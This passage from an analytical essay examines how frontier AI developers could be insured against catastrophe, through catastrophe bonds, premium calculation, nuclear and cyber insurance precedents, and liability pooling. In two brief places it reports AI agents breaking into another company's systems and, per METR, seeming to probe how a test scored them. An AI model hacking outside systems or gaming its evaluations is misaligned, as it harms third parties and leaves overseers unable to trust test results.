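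### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers faced a similar shortage with hurricanes and earthquakes, and dealt with part of it by borrowing capital from other investors through catastrophe bonds. A $500 million bond for an AI developer would work as follows:

1. The developer sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to hold the money.
2. Hedge funds and other large investors pay $500 million into the vehicle, which keeps it in safe assets such as government bonds.
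3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which does the work of an insurance premium. At 12%, it would be $60 million.
4. If a disaster meets the definition in the contract, known as the trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the $500 million to pay claims, and the investors lose it.
5. If no such disaster happens before the bond ends, often after about three years, the investors get their $500 million back.

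Investors who held this bond for three years without the disaster would collect $180 million in coupons, plus interest on the safe assets. If the disaster came in the second year, after one coupon, they would have received $60 million and lost $500 million.

For victims, the main advantage of a catastrophe bond is that the vehicle issuing it holds the full limit from the first day, whereas an insurer's promise depends on its surviving the disaster. The bond also brings in money from outside the insurance industry, which is useful if insurers already have too much AI risk. But the catastrophe bond market is small compared with insurance. By 2025, somewhat more than $50 billion of these bonds were outstanding, mostly for natural disasters, so $20 billion for a single AI developer would equal up to two-fifths of that amount.

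### Reti and Weil's plan for AI catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Weil and Reti, AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposes applying this method to frontier developers. Developers could issue the bonds voluntarily to protect themselves from lawsuits, or regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a license.

Reti and Weil assume that investors in AI catastrophe bonds should expect to lose 2% of their money each year, and add four to six times that amount to reward them for the risk. The coupon is therefore 2% plus 8% to 12%, or 10% to 14%. Past catastrophe bonds have paid multiples of roughly two to five, with the higher ones for new or poorly understood risks, so Reti and Weil place AI toward the top of that range or above it.

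Reti and Weil think leading developers could plausibly spend about $10 million each on cover, since they already put hundreds of millions of dollars a year into safety research and compliance. Five developers would together pay $50 million, which supports $500 million of cover at a 10% coupon and about $357 million at 14%. This gives Reti and Weil's range of $350 million to $500 million.

The 2% is a guess, and the amount of cover depends heavily on it.

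| Expected yearly loss | Coupon | Cover that $50 million a year would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% to 7% | $714 million to $1 billion |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| 5% | 25% to 35% | $143 million to $200 million |

All five developers would share this cover, so one disaster could use it up and leave the other four with none until someone issued a new bond. Reti and Weil call their figure a floor and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At their prices, that would cost the five developers together $300 million to $700 million a year, which they could easily pay. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, so its $10 million contribution is little more than an hour's revenue. The plan's growth depends instead on whether investors want the bonds and whether a law, or fear of lawsuits, makes developers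 issue them.

The low price also weakens the incentive to be safer. Reti and Weil want an independent Catastrophic Risk Index to rate each developer, so that safer companies pay a lower coupon. If the five shared $500 million equally, each would pay for $100 million of cover, and the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon would be $4 million a year. No leading developer would delay a model to save that much. With $5 billion of cover, the difference would be $40 million, which might pay for some extra testing but is small next to the value of releasing first.

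### Three problems with the bonds

Defining what triggers a bond's payout is harder for AI than for earthquakes, whose magnitude seismologists can measure. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. A bond could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, which would be fast but might not match the harm. Or it could pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids disputes over which company was to blame but makes careful developers share the cost of losses that a careless one caused.

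The Hugging Face break-in shows that a measurable event can be a poor guide to the damage done. A bond that paid whenever an AI system broke into another company's computers would have paid out $500 million for an incident that did far less damage. If the bond covered only physical damage to a power plant, it would pay nothing when a faulty model shut down hospital software across a country. Lawyers would dispute the wording of the trigger because $500 million would depend on it.

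Reti and Weil suggest combining the methods, so that a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability would release it to victims. This seems the most sensible of the options, but investors' money would then be locked up until the lawsuit ended, perhaps years after the bond should have. They would want a higher coupon for that, or a deadline for getting the money back even if the court had not ruled.

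Hidden information is a more serious difficulty. A company that issues a hurricane bond knows no more about next year's hurricanes than the investors do, and cannot make them less likely. An AI developer can do a great deal to prevent a disaster, and it has test results and incident reports that outsiders have not seen. A developer that had just found a weakness in its containment would be especially keen to issue a bond. Reti and Weil would require developers to publish measures of risk and submit to outside audits, and they expect organizations such as METR to supply the ratings. Some of the most useful facts, such as exactly how a model's safeguards fail, would be dangerous to publish, so investors would have to trust the auditor's judgment.

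It would be hard to learn much about the risk of an AI catastrophe from a catastrophe bond that failed to sell. Reti and Weil argue that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors disliked the trigger, distrusted the ratings or did not want to lose money on both the bond and their other AI investments.

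Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with a stock market crash, but an AI disaster would probably bring down the price of AI shares. Reti and Weil recognize this and suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. The protection could cost more than the bond earns. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into an AI catastrophe bond and expects AI shares to fall by 40% in a disaster. To recover the full $10 million, the investor would have to bet $25 million against those shares. If they rose by 10% in an ordinary year, the bet would lose $2.5 million, while the bond would pay $1 million to $1.4 million. Options that pay only in a crash might be cheaper, but their sellers would also charge for the risk of an AI disaster. The most likely buyers of the bonds are investors who own few AI shares, and they are hard to find among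 large funds that follow the market.

A crash would raise the price of the bonds, but it would not reduce what victims receive, because the vehicle keeps the collateral in safe assets. This makes the payout more secure than one from an insurer that owns AI shares or from a developer whose balance sheet the same disaster has damaged.

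## Whether a premium can be calculated

An insurer willing to cover a frontier developer still has to set a premium. The probability of a disaster is only one part of that premium, and for a very large policy it may be a small part. This weakens some critics' argument that nobody can calculate a sound premium because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base it on.

### The parts of a premium

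The yearly premium on a policy against a rare disaster has to cover the loss the insurer expects, the return investors want on the capital behind the policy, a charge for not knowing the odds, and the insurer's expenses. As a formula,

premium = (E + cK + U) / (1 − x)

E is the expected loss, K is the capital held against the policy, and c is the yearly return that investors want on that capital above the safe interest rate. U is the charge for uncertainty, and x is the share of the premium spent on expenses such as salaries and commissions. If expenses take 15 cents of each premium dollar, the other 85 cents must cover the expected loss, the return on capital and the uncertainty charge. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put expenses at 30% of the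 premium for the commercial pool that insured reactors and 15% for insurers owned by the power companies.

The expected loss is the chance of a disaster multiplied by what the insurer would pay. Suppose the insurer would pay $10 billion, and its advisers' estimates of the yearly chance range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between $1 million and $100 million a year. The insurer has to weight the estimates by how likely it thinks each is to be right, rather than simply choose a middle figure such as 1 in 1,000. If it thinks the two extremes are equally likely, its expected loss is $50.5 million. Even if it gives the higher estimate only a 10% chance of being right, its expected loss is $10.9 million, of which $10 million comes from that estimate.

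That average already allows for doubt about the odds, but insurers usually add a further charge because an error in the estimate affects every policy in every year. An insurer that covers five developers for ten years has about a 39% chance of at least one disaster if the true odds are 1 in 100 a year, and about a 0.5% chance if they are 1 in 10,000. Adding more developers to the pool does not correct the error. The simplest way to set the charge is to price as if the pessimists were right, which adds $49.5 million to the $50.5 million.

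Capital can cost far more than this. Suppose a law requires a $2 billion limit and the insurer holds the full amount in cash, as the vehicle behind a catastrophe bond would. The cash earns safe interest, but investors want another 8% a year for putting it at risk, so the developer has to pay them $160 million a year even if a disaster is almost impossible. The table adds the expected loss and expenses of 15%, with no charge for uncertainty.

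| Yearly chance of a disaster | Expected loss | Premium with $2 billion of capital | Premium with $500 million of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.2 million | $188 million | $47 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | $191 million | $49 million |
| 1 in 100 | $20 million | $212 million | $71 million |

If an insurer holds enough capital to cover the full payout, making the disaster a hundred times more likely raises the premium by only 12%. An insurer that knew very little about the odds could therefore still set a price within a fairly narrow range. But the premium would be a poor measure of how dangerous the developer was, since most of it would cover the cost of holding the capital.

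Holding the full $2 billion is the most expensive case, and large insurers that share a policy can hold much less. Chernick and colleagues calculated the effect of a hypothetical accident in 1980 that used up all $460 million of the nuclear pool's property and liability cover. Foreign reinsurers would have paid half. The other half would have cost the US insurers in the study about 4% of a year's profits and well under 1% of their net worth. Chernick and colleagues concluded that nuclear losses worried insurers less than the ordinary fluctuations of their business.

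Trout expects insurers to charge developers 6% to 10% of the limit, which is high compared with other lines of insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts typical rates at 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for technology companies' errors and omissions. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 and expenses take 15% of the premium, a 6% rate would cover the cost of holding capital equal to about half the limit, and a 10% rate would cover nearly all of it. Rates that high make sense if insurers do not expect to spread the risk or are adding a large charge for uncertainty.

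### Too little data and very heavy tails

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the lack of historical data as the core challenge of insuring AI risks. As a statistical rule of thumb, n years without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly odds above about 3/n. If five developers operate for ten years without a disaster, those 50 developer-years rule out only odds above about 6% a year for each developer. Showing that the odds are below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 disaster-free developer-years, or 600 years with five developers.

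Even this assumes that each year helps predict the next. Trout and colleagues expect an insurer's private claims data to lose value quickly because models change so fast, which leaves insurers less reason to collect it.

The size of a disaster is as hard to estimate as its likelihood. Suppose that every AI accident costs at least $100 million, and that losses ten times larger are ten times rarer. Then one accident in 10 costs more than $1 billion, one in 100 costs more than $10 billion, and so on. Accidents between $100 million and $1 billion add about $230 million to the average cost of an accident, and so does each tenfold range above that. With no upper limit on losses, the average is infinite.

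This example follows a power law. If the smallest accident costs m, the chance that an accident costs more than x is (m/x)^a, where a smaller a means a heavier tail. The average cost is am/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1, and infinite when a is 1 or less. Real losses can't be infinite, because they can't exceed everything people have. But with a tail this heavy, the expected loss depends mainly on the worst case the analyst considers, and no data exist to show what that worst case should be.

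The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in 2009. He showed that when people have little evidence about how bad a catastrophe could be, their uncertainty can itself make the tail of the probability distribution so heavy that the expected harm to their welfare has no finite value. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this result holds only under special conditions, including very strong risk aversion and a society that cannot learn and respond in time. Their debate was about how much society should spend to avoid a disaster, whereas an insurer has a smaller problem because its contract limits how much it can lose.

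### What a limit solves

The table shows how much a limit helps. Every accident costs at least $100 million, and the policy pays up to $2 billion.

| Tail | Chance that an accident costs over $10 billion | Average cost of an accident | Average payout under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (a = 2) | 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | $195 million |
| Heavy (a = 1) | 1 in 100 | Infinite | $400 million |
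| Very heavy (a = 0.5) | 1 in 10 | Infinite | $794 million |

Under a policy with a payout limit, the average payout is only four times as large when the loss distribution has no finite average as when it has a modest one. If an accident happens once in 100 years, the insurer's expected loss is between about $2 million and $8 million a year, and it can charge for the higher figure without raising the premium much. Heavy tails therefore do not stop an insurer from pricing a limited policy.

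The premium omits much of the danger. In the middle row, the policy would pay the full damage in 95% of accidents. But if the worst possible loss were $10 trillion, the average accident would cost about $1.25 billion, and the policy would pay about a third of that on average.

Weil accepts this limitation. He thinks insurers will price reasonably likely harms well, but extreme and very unlikely catastrophes will hardly affect the premium, since the insurer could not pay for one either. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep government oversight of the dangers the premium leaves out.

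Weil argues that insurers can work around the shortage of data because they do not need to know the true odds. They "need only a price they are prepared to stand behind", which they can set high where there is little evidence. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and in 1957 they formed pools to cover reactors that had never melted down. Weil thinks the extra charge for uncertainty could be useful, because a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate.

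These examples show that insurers will price a new risk, but not that they will price it correctly. The government also helped the reactor pools by capping the industry's liability and promising money beyond the private cover. Weil expects the market to correct mistakes, since an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses customers. For ordinary claims this works within a few years. But suppose the true odds of a disaster are 1 in 100 a year for each developer, and one insurer charges as if they were 1 in 10,000. With five developers, there is a 60% chance that ten years pass without a disaster. The insurer would probably spend that decade winning customers from more cautious rivals, with no claim to reveal its error.

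### The record in cyber insurance

Insurers' past pricing of other rare disasters is the nearest thing to a test. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews the cases of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Its main measure is the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums, and it treats 40% to 60% as the usual target. A ratio above 90% suggests that insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests that they charged too much.

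According to Trout, the 2017 cyberattacks WannaCry and NotPetya cost insurers $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Yet the loss ratio on cyber insurance that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Among the insurers that sold the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017, and they usually recovered within a year or two. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, again without a large rise in premiums. Trout concludes that cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well overall.

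The NotPetya evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the loss fell on silent cover in other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion on its property policies. Those claims do not appear in the cyber loss ratio, so a low ratio in 2017 does not show that cyber insurers had charged enough for an attack of that size. By Trout's own standard, a ratio of 32.4% is also a sign of overcharging.

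Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised premiums to catch up. Trout attributes the surge to COVID-19, when criminals exploited people's fear and the sudden move to working from home, and he sees it as a failure to foresee the pandemic. He may be right, but cyber insurers still had to pay for the attacks. An insurer of AI developers would be just as exposed to events that change how criminals behave.

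Trout also notes that cyber insurers stay profitable partly by excluding catastrophes or setting low limits on them. Estimates of what a cyber catastrophe would cost vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. A 2019 estimate was $23.8 billion in insured US losses, while a 2023 estimate was $1.1 trillion in damage to the US economy over five years. Trout thinks comparable estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten. Even a tenfold difference would mean that cyber insurers could still be badly wrong about the worst case after more than two decades in the business.

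### Life and property insurers in the pandemic

COVID-19 allows a cleaner comparison because it affected several kinds of insurance at once. Life insurers had prepared for a pandemic by modeling epidemics from historical death rates, and European rules require them to hold capital against one. Trout reports that they came through fairly well. Luck probably helped too, because the disease killed mainly older people, who tend to carry less life insurance than parents with young children.

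Many property insurers that sold business interruption cover, which replaces income when a business has to close, had not considered that governments might shut whole economies for months. They took heavy losses. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled otherwise.

Insurers knew that pandemics happen. Life insurers had a direct reason to ask how many policyholders one might kill, but property insurers had failed to work out how one would lead to claims on their policies. An insurer of AI developers could make the same mistake if, for example, it carefully modeled a cyberattack by a developer's agents but never considered that regulators would respond by switching off a model that thousands of hospitals and banks depend on.

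### What nuclear premiums revealed

Trout's most striking evidence comes from nuclear power. He reports that a 1981 study found insurers' premiums implied one accident with serious damage to a reactor's core in about 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned study in 1975 had estimated one in 20,000. The gap is fiftyfold, though Trout calls it two orders of magnitude (a hundredfold). He cites a 1992 review to argue that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

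In a 1981 study for the design of an insurance fund to cover the cost of closing damaged reactors, Chernick and colleagues ran a version of the premium formula backwards to estimate the chance of an accident from the premium. Property insurers charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year to cover one reactor for $300 million. They took off 30% for expenses and assumed that 75% of the remainder was for accidents that would use up the whole limit. At the lower premium, that leaves $525,000 a year to cover a $300 million loss, which implies an annual chance of 1 in 571. At the higher premium, the chance is 1 in 327. Premiums for three other kinds of reactor policy gave figures between 1 in 140 and 1 in 492.

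These odds are rough because they include whatever insurers added for uncertainty and ignore the interest insurers earned on premiums. A large safety margin makes an insurer seem to expect more accidents than it does. Trout's 1 in 400 is well within the range, but the range is wide.

More importantly, the premiums were for 1981, two years after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chernick and colleagues also counted one past accident, Three Mile Island, in 416 reactor-years of experience with large US reactors of the usual type. An insurer in 1981 could have reached 1 in 400 by dividing those numbers, so the premiums aren't evidence that insurers foresaw the danger better than the government's engineers did.

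An earlier, more useful estimate came from Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner. In 1973, at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant, he used liability premiums to put the odds of a major accident at 1 in 1,700. That was about 12 times higher than the official figure that followed, and he published it six years before the accident at the plant. But he treated the price of the last million dollars of cover as if it reflected only the chance of a very large accident. Chernick and colleagues rejected this method because reactor owners had to buy the full amount of cover, so the price of the last million might not have meant anything to the insurer.

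The 1992 review does not settle the question either. In *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), the NRC's executive director reported that the risk had fallen substantially since the 1970s but warned that its absolute level was very uncertain. The report does not discuss premiums, so the verdict in favor of the insurers is Trout's own inference.

Engineers disagreed widely about the risk of core damage even after Three Mile Island. An NRC memo (1982) passed on a new estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, based on that accident and two near-accidents. The nuclear industry's safety institute replied that this was thirty times too high (NRC, 1983). The institute had counted the safe years up to 1982 but not the near-accidents after 1979, and had assumed that repairs made since Three Mile Island would work.

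| Estimate | Odds of a serious accident per reactor-year | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Denenberg, from liability premiums | 1 in 1,700 | Before Three Mile Island |
| Government-commissioned study of 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | Before |
| Chernick and colleagues, from four kinds of premium | 1 in 140 to 1 in 571 | After |
| Chernick and colleagues, from accidents so far | 1 in 416 | After |
| NRC memo, from near-accidents | 1 in 222 to 1 in 588 | After |
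| Industry institute | About 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 17,600 | After |

The official 1975 figure looks too low. If it had been right, the chance of at least one such accident in 416 reactor-years would have been about 2%. Insurers' caution was closer to the truth, whether or not they understood reactors better. Similarly, a high premium for AI set out of ignorance might be closer to the true risk than a developer's confident estimate.

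The nuclear insurers' long record of profits is weaker evidence, because any insurer of rare disasters will look profitable in the years when none occur. Trout points out that they have passed a shrinking share of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence. But he also says that, after inflation, their maximum cover has not risen substantially since 1957.

### Risks insurers know about and risks they miss

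Trout concludes from his four cases that insurers price a risk competently if they know it exists, even when its odds are uncertain, as with reactor accidents and deaths in a pandemic. He says they fail, sometimes ruinously, with risks that never occurred to them, such as the lockdowns of 2020 or an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001. He adds that governments and markets failed to foresee those events too.

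If he is right, naming AI catastrophes in advance should make them easier to insure. His example is the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000. Publicity in the 1990s led insurers to exclude Y2K losses and press their customers to fix their systems. But those insurers mostly avoided the risk, whereas an AI developer needs insurers to cover it.

Four cases cannot prove the rule, because Trout chose them and sorted the risks after he knew how each had turned out. A loss that surprised insurers therefore goes into the group they had not thought of, and a line that made money goes into the group they understood. A proper test would require classifying risks before their outcomes are known. The classification also depends on how a risk is described, as pandemics show, because insurers knew about the disease but missed its consequences.

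AI poses some risks that insurers can foresee and others that they cannot. Insurers already discuss attacks on power grids, engineered pandemics and the failure of a widely used model. But AI systems are gaining new abilities quickly, and some harms will come from abilities that no one has thought to test. If a policy covered only the perils it named, the insurer would not have to pay for unforeseen harms, and their victims would get no compensation from it.

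### Pricing one developer

Even if insurers could set the right total price for the industry, they might be unable to tell which developers deserve a discount. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raise this doubt in a 2025 paper on the lessons of cyber insurance, which Trout discusses in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. They argue that cyber insurers base premiums heavily on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry, so a careful company can pay much the same as a careless one of the same size. Schwarcz and Wolff expect pricing to be at least as hard for frontier AI.

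Trout concedes that the challenge is "undeniable", but argues that even a crude price limits how much a company does. If a premium rises with the scale of a developer's operations, the developer has a reason to train fewer risky models or release them more slowly. Trout thinks this limit would be useful because competition pushes developers to do too much as well as to take too little care. Insurers can also require a particular safeguard as a condition of coverage, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication.

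The restraint may not be strong enough. A $200 million premium is about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but twice the revenue of a developer that earns $100 million a year. A crude premium based on a fixed coverage limit would therefore restrain only the smaller developers.

An insurer must also choose what to base the premium on. Total computing power is easy to check, but safety testing uses computing power too, so a developer that tested more would pay more. A premium based on the number of users would not reflect the risk of accidents before release.

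Nuclear insurance offers some hope for finer pricing. The US pool for reactor owners, American Nuclear Insurers, sends engineers to inspect each plant and adds a surcharge if the plant scores badly. Trout reports that these scores correlate with the NRC's reports and with an industry safety index that is normally private. However, Chernick and colleagues found that liability premiums in 1981 ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 per reactor mainly because of the plant's size and the number of people and value of property nearby. Reactors also change much more slowly than AI models, and an inspector can return to the same one year after year.

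### What evaluations and audits could add

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use test results in place of missing claims data. An insurer could run a developer's agent through thousands of simulated tasks, count how often it does something harmful, and factor that rate into the premium. Penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break into a company's systems, are a similar tool in cyber insurance.

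Testing would work best for common failures. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without causing harm. By the rule of thumb for disaster-free years, its true rate of harm is probably below 1 in 1,000 tasks. If customers then give it 10 million tasks a day, it could still cause up to 10,000 harmful incidents a day. The test would also be far too small to detect a catastrophe that happens once in a billion tasks.

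Other tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as break into a utility's control system. These could be more useful to a catastrophe insurer, because a model cannot cause a disaster that requires an ability it lacks. But a model can fail a test and succeed later with better tools or more attempts. Scores may also be unreliable if the model treats a test differently from real work. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them.

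Audits could check things that a test of the model cannot, such as who has access to its weights and whether staff can shut it down. Trout and colleagues want the industry to develop a rating schedule, like the ones fire insurers use, that would give developers a discount for each safeguard. Fire insurers can set their discounts by comparing buildings that burned with buildings that did not, but nobody can yet say how much a given safeguard reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the first discounts would be guesses.

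The discounts would also be modest. For the $2 billion policy with full capital, a developer that convinced its insurer that the yearly chance of a disaster was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 would cut its premium from $212 million to $191 million. For a rich developer, good test results might matter more for persuading the insurer to sell the policy at all than for lowering the premium.

### Scenario exercises

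Insurers can also prepare for events that have never happened by estimating their cost. Carpenter and colleagues propose an AI version of an exercise that the US Treasury has run for terrorism since 2016. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplied the coordinates of the crash and an assumption about how quickly the cloud service would recover. Insurers then calculated how much they would pay and how much the government would pay.

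All but the smallest insurers in the program have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. By one estimate, more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

An AI scenario could describe a flaw in one company's model that let attackers take over AI agents at thousands of businesses. Insurers would have to search their cyber, property and liability policies for losses, which would also reveal some of their silent cover, meaning risks that a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes. A similar exercise about a three-month lockdown might have helped property insurers in 2019.

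Such an exercise estimates how large a loss would be, but not how likely it is. The probability would have to come from another source, such as surveys of experts. Loss estimates still help in setting a premium, because the cost of capital depends on how much insurers could lose at once, and capital can be the largest part of the premium. If an insurer concluded from the scenarios that it could safely hold $500 million against a $2 billion policy instead of the full amount, the premium at a loss probability of 1 in 100 would fall from $212 million to $71 million. The scenarios could also show that AI losses would strike so many policies together that insurers should hold more capital.

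Carpenter and colleagues recognize that AI catastrophes could be much larger than terrorist attacks, and that one could set off others. They recommend experimenting anyway, and argue that underwriters' habits would restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency. They cite as evidence official reports that the terrorism program has strengthened the private market. But under that program the government also promises to pay most of the losses from an extreme attack, and it first made that promise 14 years before the exercises began. The market's recovery is therefore weak evidence of how much the exercises improved insurers' prices.

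## Paying for losses that exceed private cover

Even a well-priced policy pays only up to its limit. A $500 million policy, about the most Trout thinks insurers would sell one developer without government help, would pay 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. Proposals for covering the rest would charge the developer's competitors, the insurance industry, taxpayers, or the developer itself, which would pay in advance.

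Suppose one of five frontier developers causes a disaster and courts award the victims $100 billion. The developer has a $500 million policy, and victims can get $10 billion from its assets. The table shows how much each party would pay, in billions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Insurers | The developer | Other companies in the industry | Government | Unpaid unless Congress acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
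| Ordinary law | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 89.5 |
| US nuclear rules, at today's amounts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 0 | 83.7 |
| Mutual with $4 billion from each developer | 0.5 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 73.5 |
| Compulsory pool of insurers with a $20 billion limit | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Shared residual liability | 0.5 | 10 | 89.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Punitive damages for near misses | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 89.5 |
| State indemnity above the private policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
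| Backstop like the one for terrorism | 36 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

Punitive damages for near misses do not change the split because the developer pays them earlier, after smaller accidents. The developer also pays for the state indemnity in advance, through a fee. The terrorism row describes a case in which the victims had insurance for all their losses and nobody then sued the developer.

### The three layers of nuclear cover

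In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act determines who pays when a reactor harms the public. Congress passed it in 1957 to persuade companies to build reactors, and has extended it to the end of 2065.

The first layer is private insurance. Each site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most that insurers will sell. The average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3% of the limit, while Trout expects AI developers to pay 6% to 10%. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the policies, says the $500 million is a lifetime total for the site, so each claim leaves less for later ones.

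Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A 5% surcharge can bring the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years.

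Each owner must show every year that it could pay, for example with a surety bond, a letter of credit or its financial statements. If an owner defaults, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf and then has a claim on the owner's property, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

Reactor owners owe nothing above the $16.3 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but victims get more only if Congress approves it, and the Act does not specify an amount or where the money would come from.

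No US accident has come close to these limits. Three Mile Island, which produced the most claims, cost the insurers about $71 million. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that a similar accident involving three reactors at one US site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because a separate second layer would apply to each reactor.

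Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can rely on being paid, probably sooner than through an ordinary lawsuit. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

The limit also weakens the owner's incentive to prevent the largest accidents. After a $100 billion accident, an owner with one reactor would owe $166 million whether or not the accident happened at its reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor would also lose it, which is probably the stronger deterrent. An AI developer might lose less, because it could keep its computers, data and staff after withdrawing a model.

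Copying the second layer would be harder with five developers than with 95 reactors. Raising $15 billion would take $3 billion from each, which is about two weeks of Anthropic's current revenue but 100 times Mistral's annualized revenue in mid-2025. The Act requires at most $74 million of insurance for reactors under 100 megawatts, and their owners owe nothing after someone else's accident. The government pays for damage above that insurance until the total reaches $560 million. An AI law could treat small developers the same way, although a small developer's model is not necessarily less dangerous.

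### Pools, mutuals and compulsory cover

The US nuclear industry insures its liability through a pool of insurers and damage to its own plants through a mutual. The pool, American Nuclear Insurers, is the only seller of nuclear liability insurance in the country. Power companies own the mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. After Three Mile Island, regulators began requiring insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged plant. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and only the mutual currently sells this insurance. The mutual is therefore a good precedent for companies insuring each other, but a weaker one for a mutual that compensates the public.

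Dattani, whose company AIUC would stand to gain, argues that a mutual of frontier developers would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. Trout and colleagues imagine a not-for-profit mutual that works with ordinary insurers but gets most of its money from other sources. They argue that developers underfund safety research because their rivals would share the benefits, and that a mutual could pay for it on behalf of all its members.

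A mutual cannot pay victims more than its members have put in or promised, plus any reinsurance. In the example, each of the five developers has contributed $4 billion, so the fund pays $20 billion. Victims could have collected $4 billion of that from the developer that caused the disaster anyway, so they gain $16 billion from the other members. The fund would then have no money left for a second disaster that year.

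Developers might also refuse to join a mutual. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals would expect to pay for their accidents, and members would have to let competitors examine their work. Competitors can share a mutual, as many of the largest US law firms do. But a law firm's malpractice claims are small enough for the other members to absorb, and the losses from an AI disaster may not be.

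If developers did not form a mutual, the law could create a joint underwriting association, a pool of insurers, approved or compelled by regulators, that together cover a risk the market avoids. In the 1970s many US states set up such associations when doctors could not find malpractice insurance. Insurers doing business in a state typically had to join and share the losses in proportion to the premiums they collected there.

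A compulsory pool with a $20 billion limit would pay the victims in the example 40 times as much as the private policy. Its loss would equal about 2% of the capital of US property and casualty insurers, so the industry could bear it. But somebody would have to set the premium, and if it were too low, insurers would probably recover the shortfall by charging other customers, such as shopkeepers and drivers, more.

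A pool with no competitors could also charge too much. For a voluntary pool like the nuclear one, Trout suggests regulators could control premiums or encourage the industry to form a rival mutual insurer.

### Charging other developers for what one cannot pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, all the others be required to pay the rest. He bases the scheme on state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

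This proposal would raise the most private money. The other four developers would owe $89.5 billion. If their shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the largest bill would be $35.8 billion and the smallest about $9 billion. A developer with only $2 billion would go bankrupt, and the law would have to specify whether the other three owed the difference. The disaster might also scare off customers and investors across the industry when the bills arrived. The nuclear rules reduce this danger by spreading payments over several years, but victims then wait longer.

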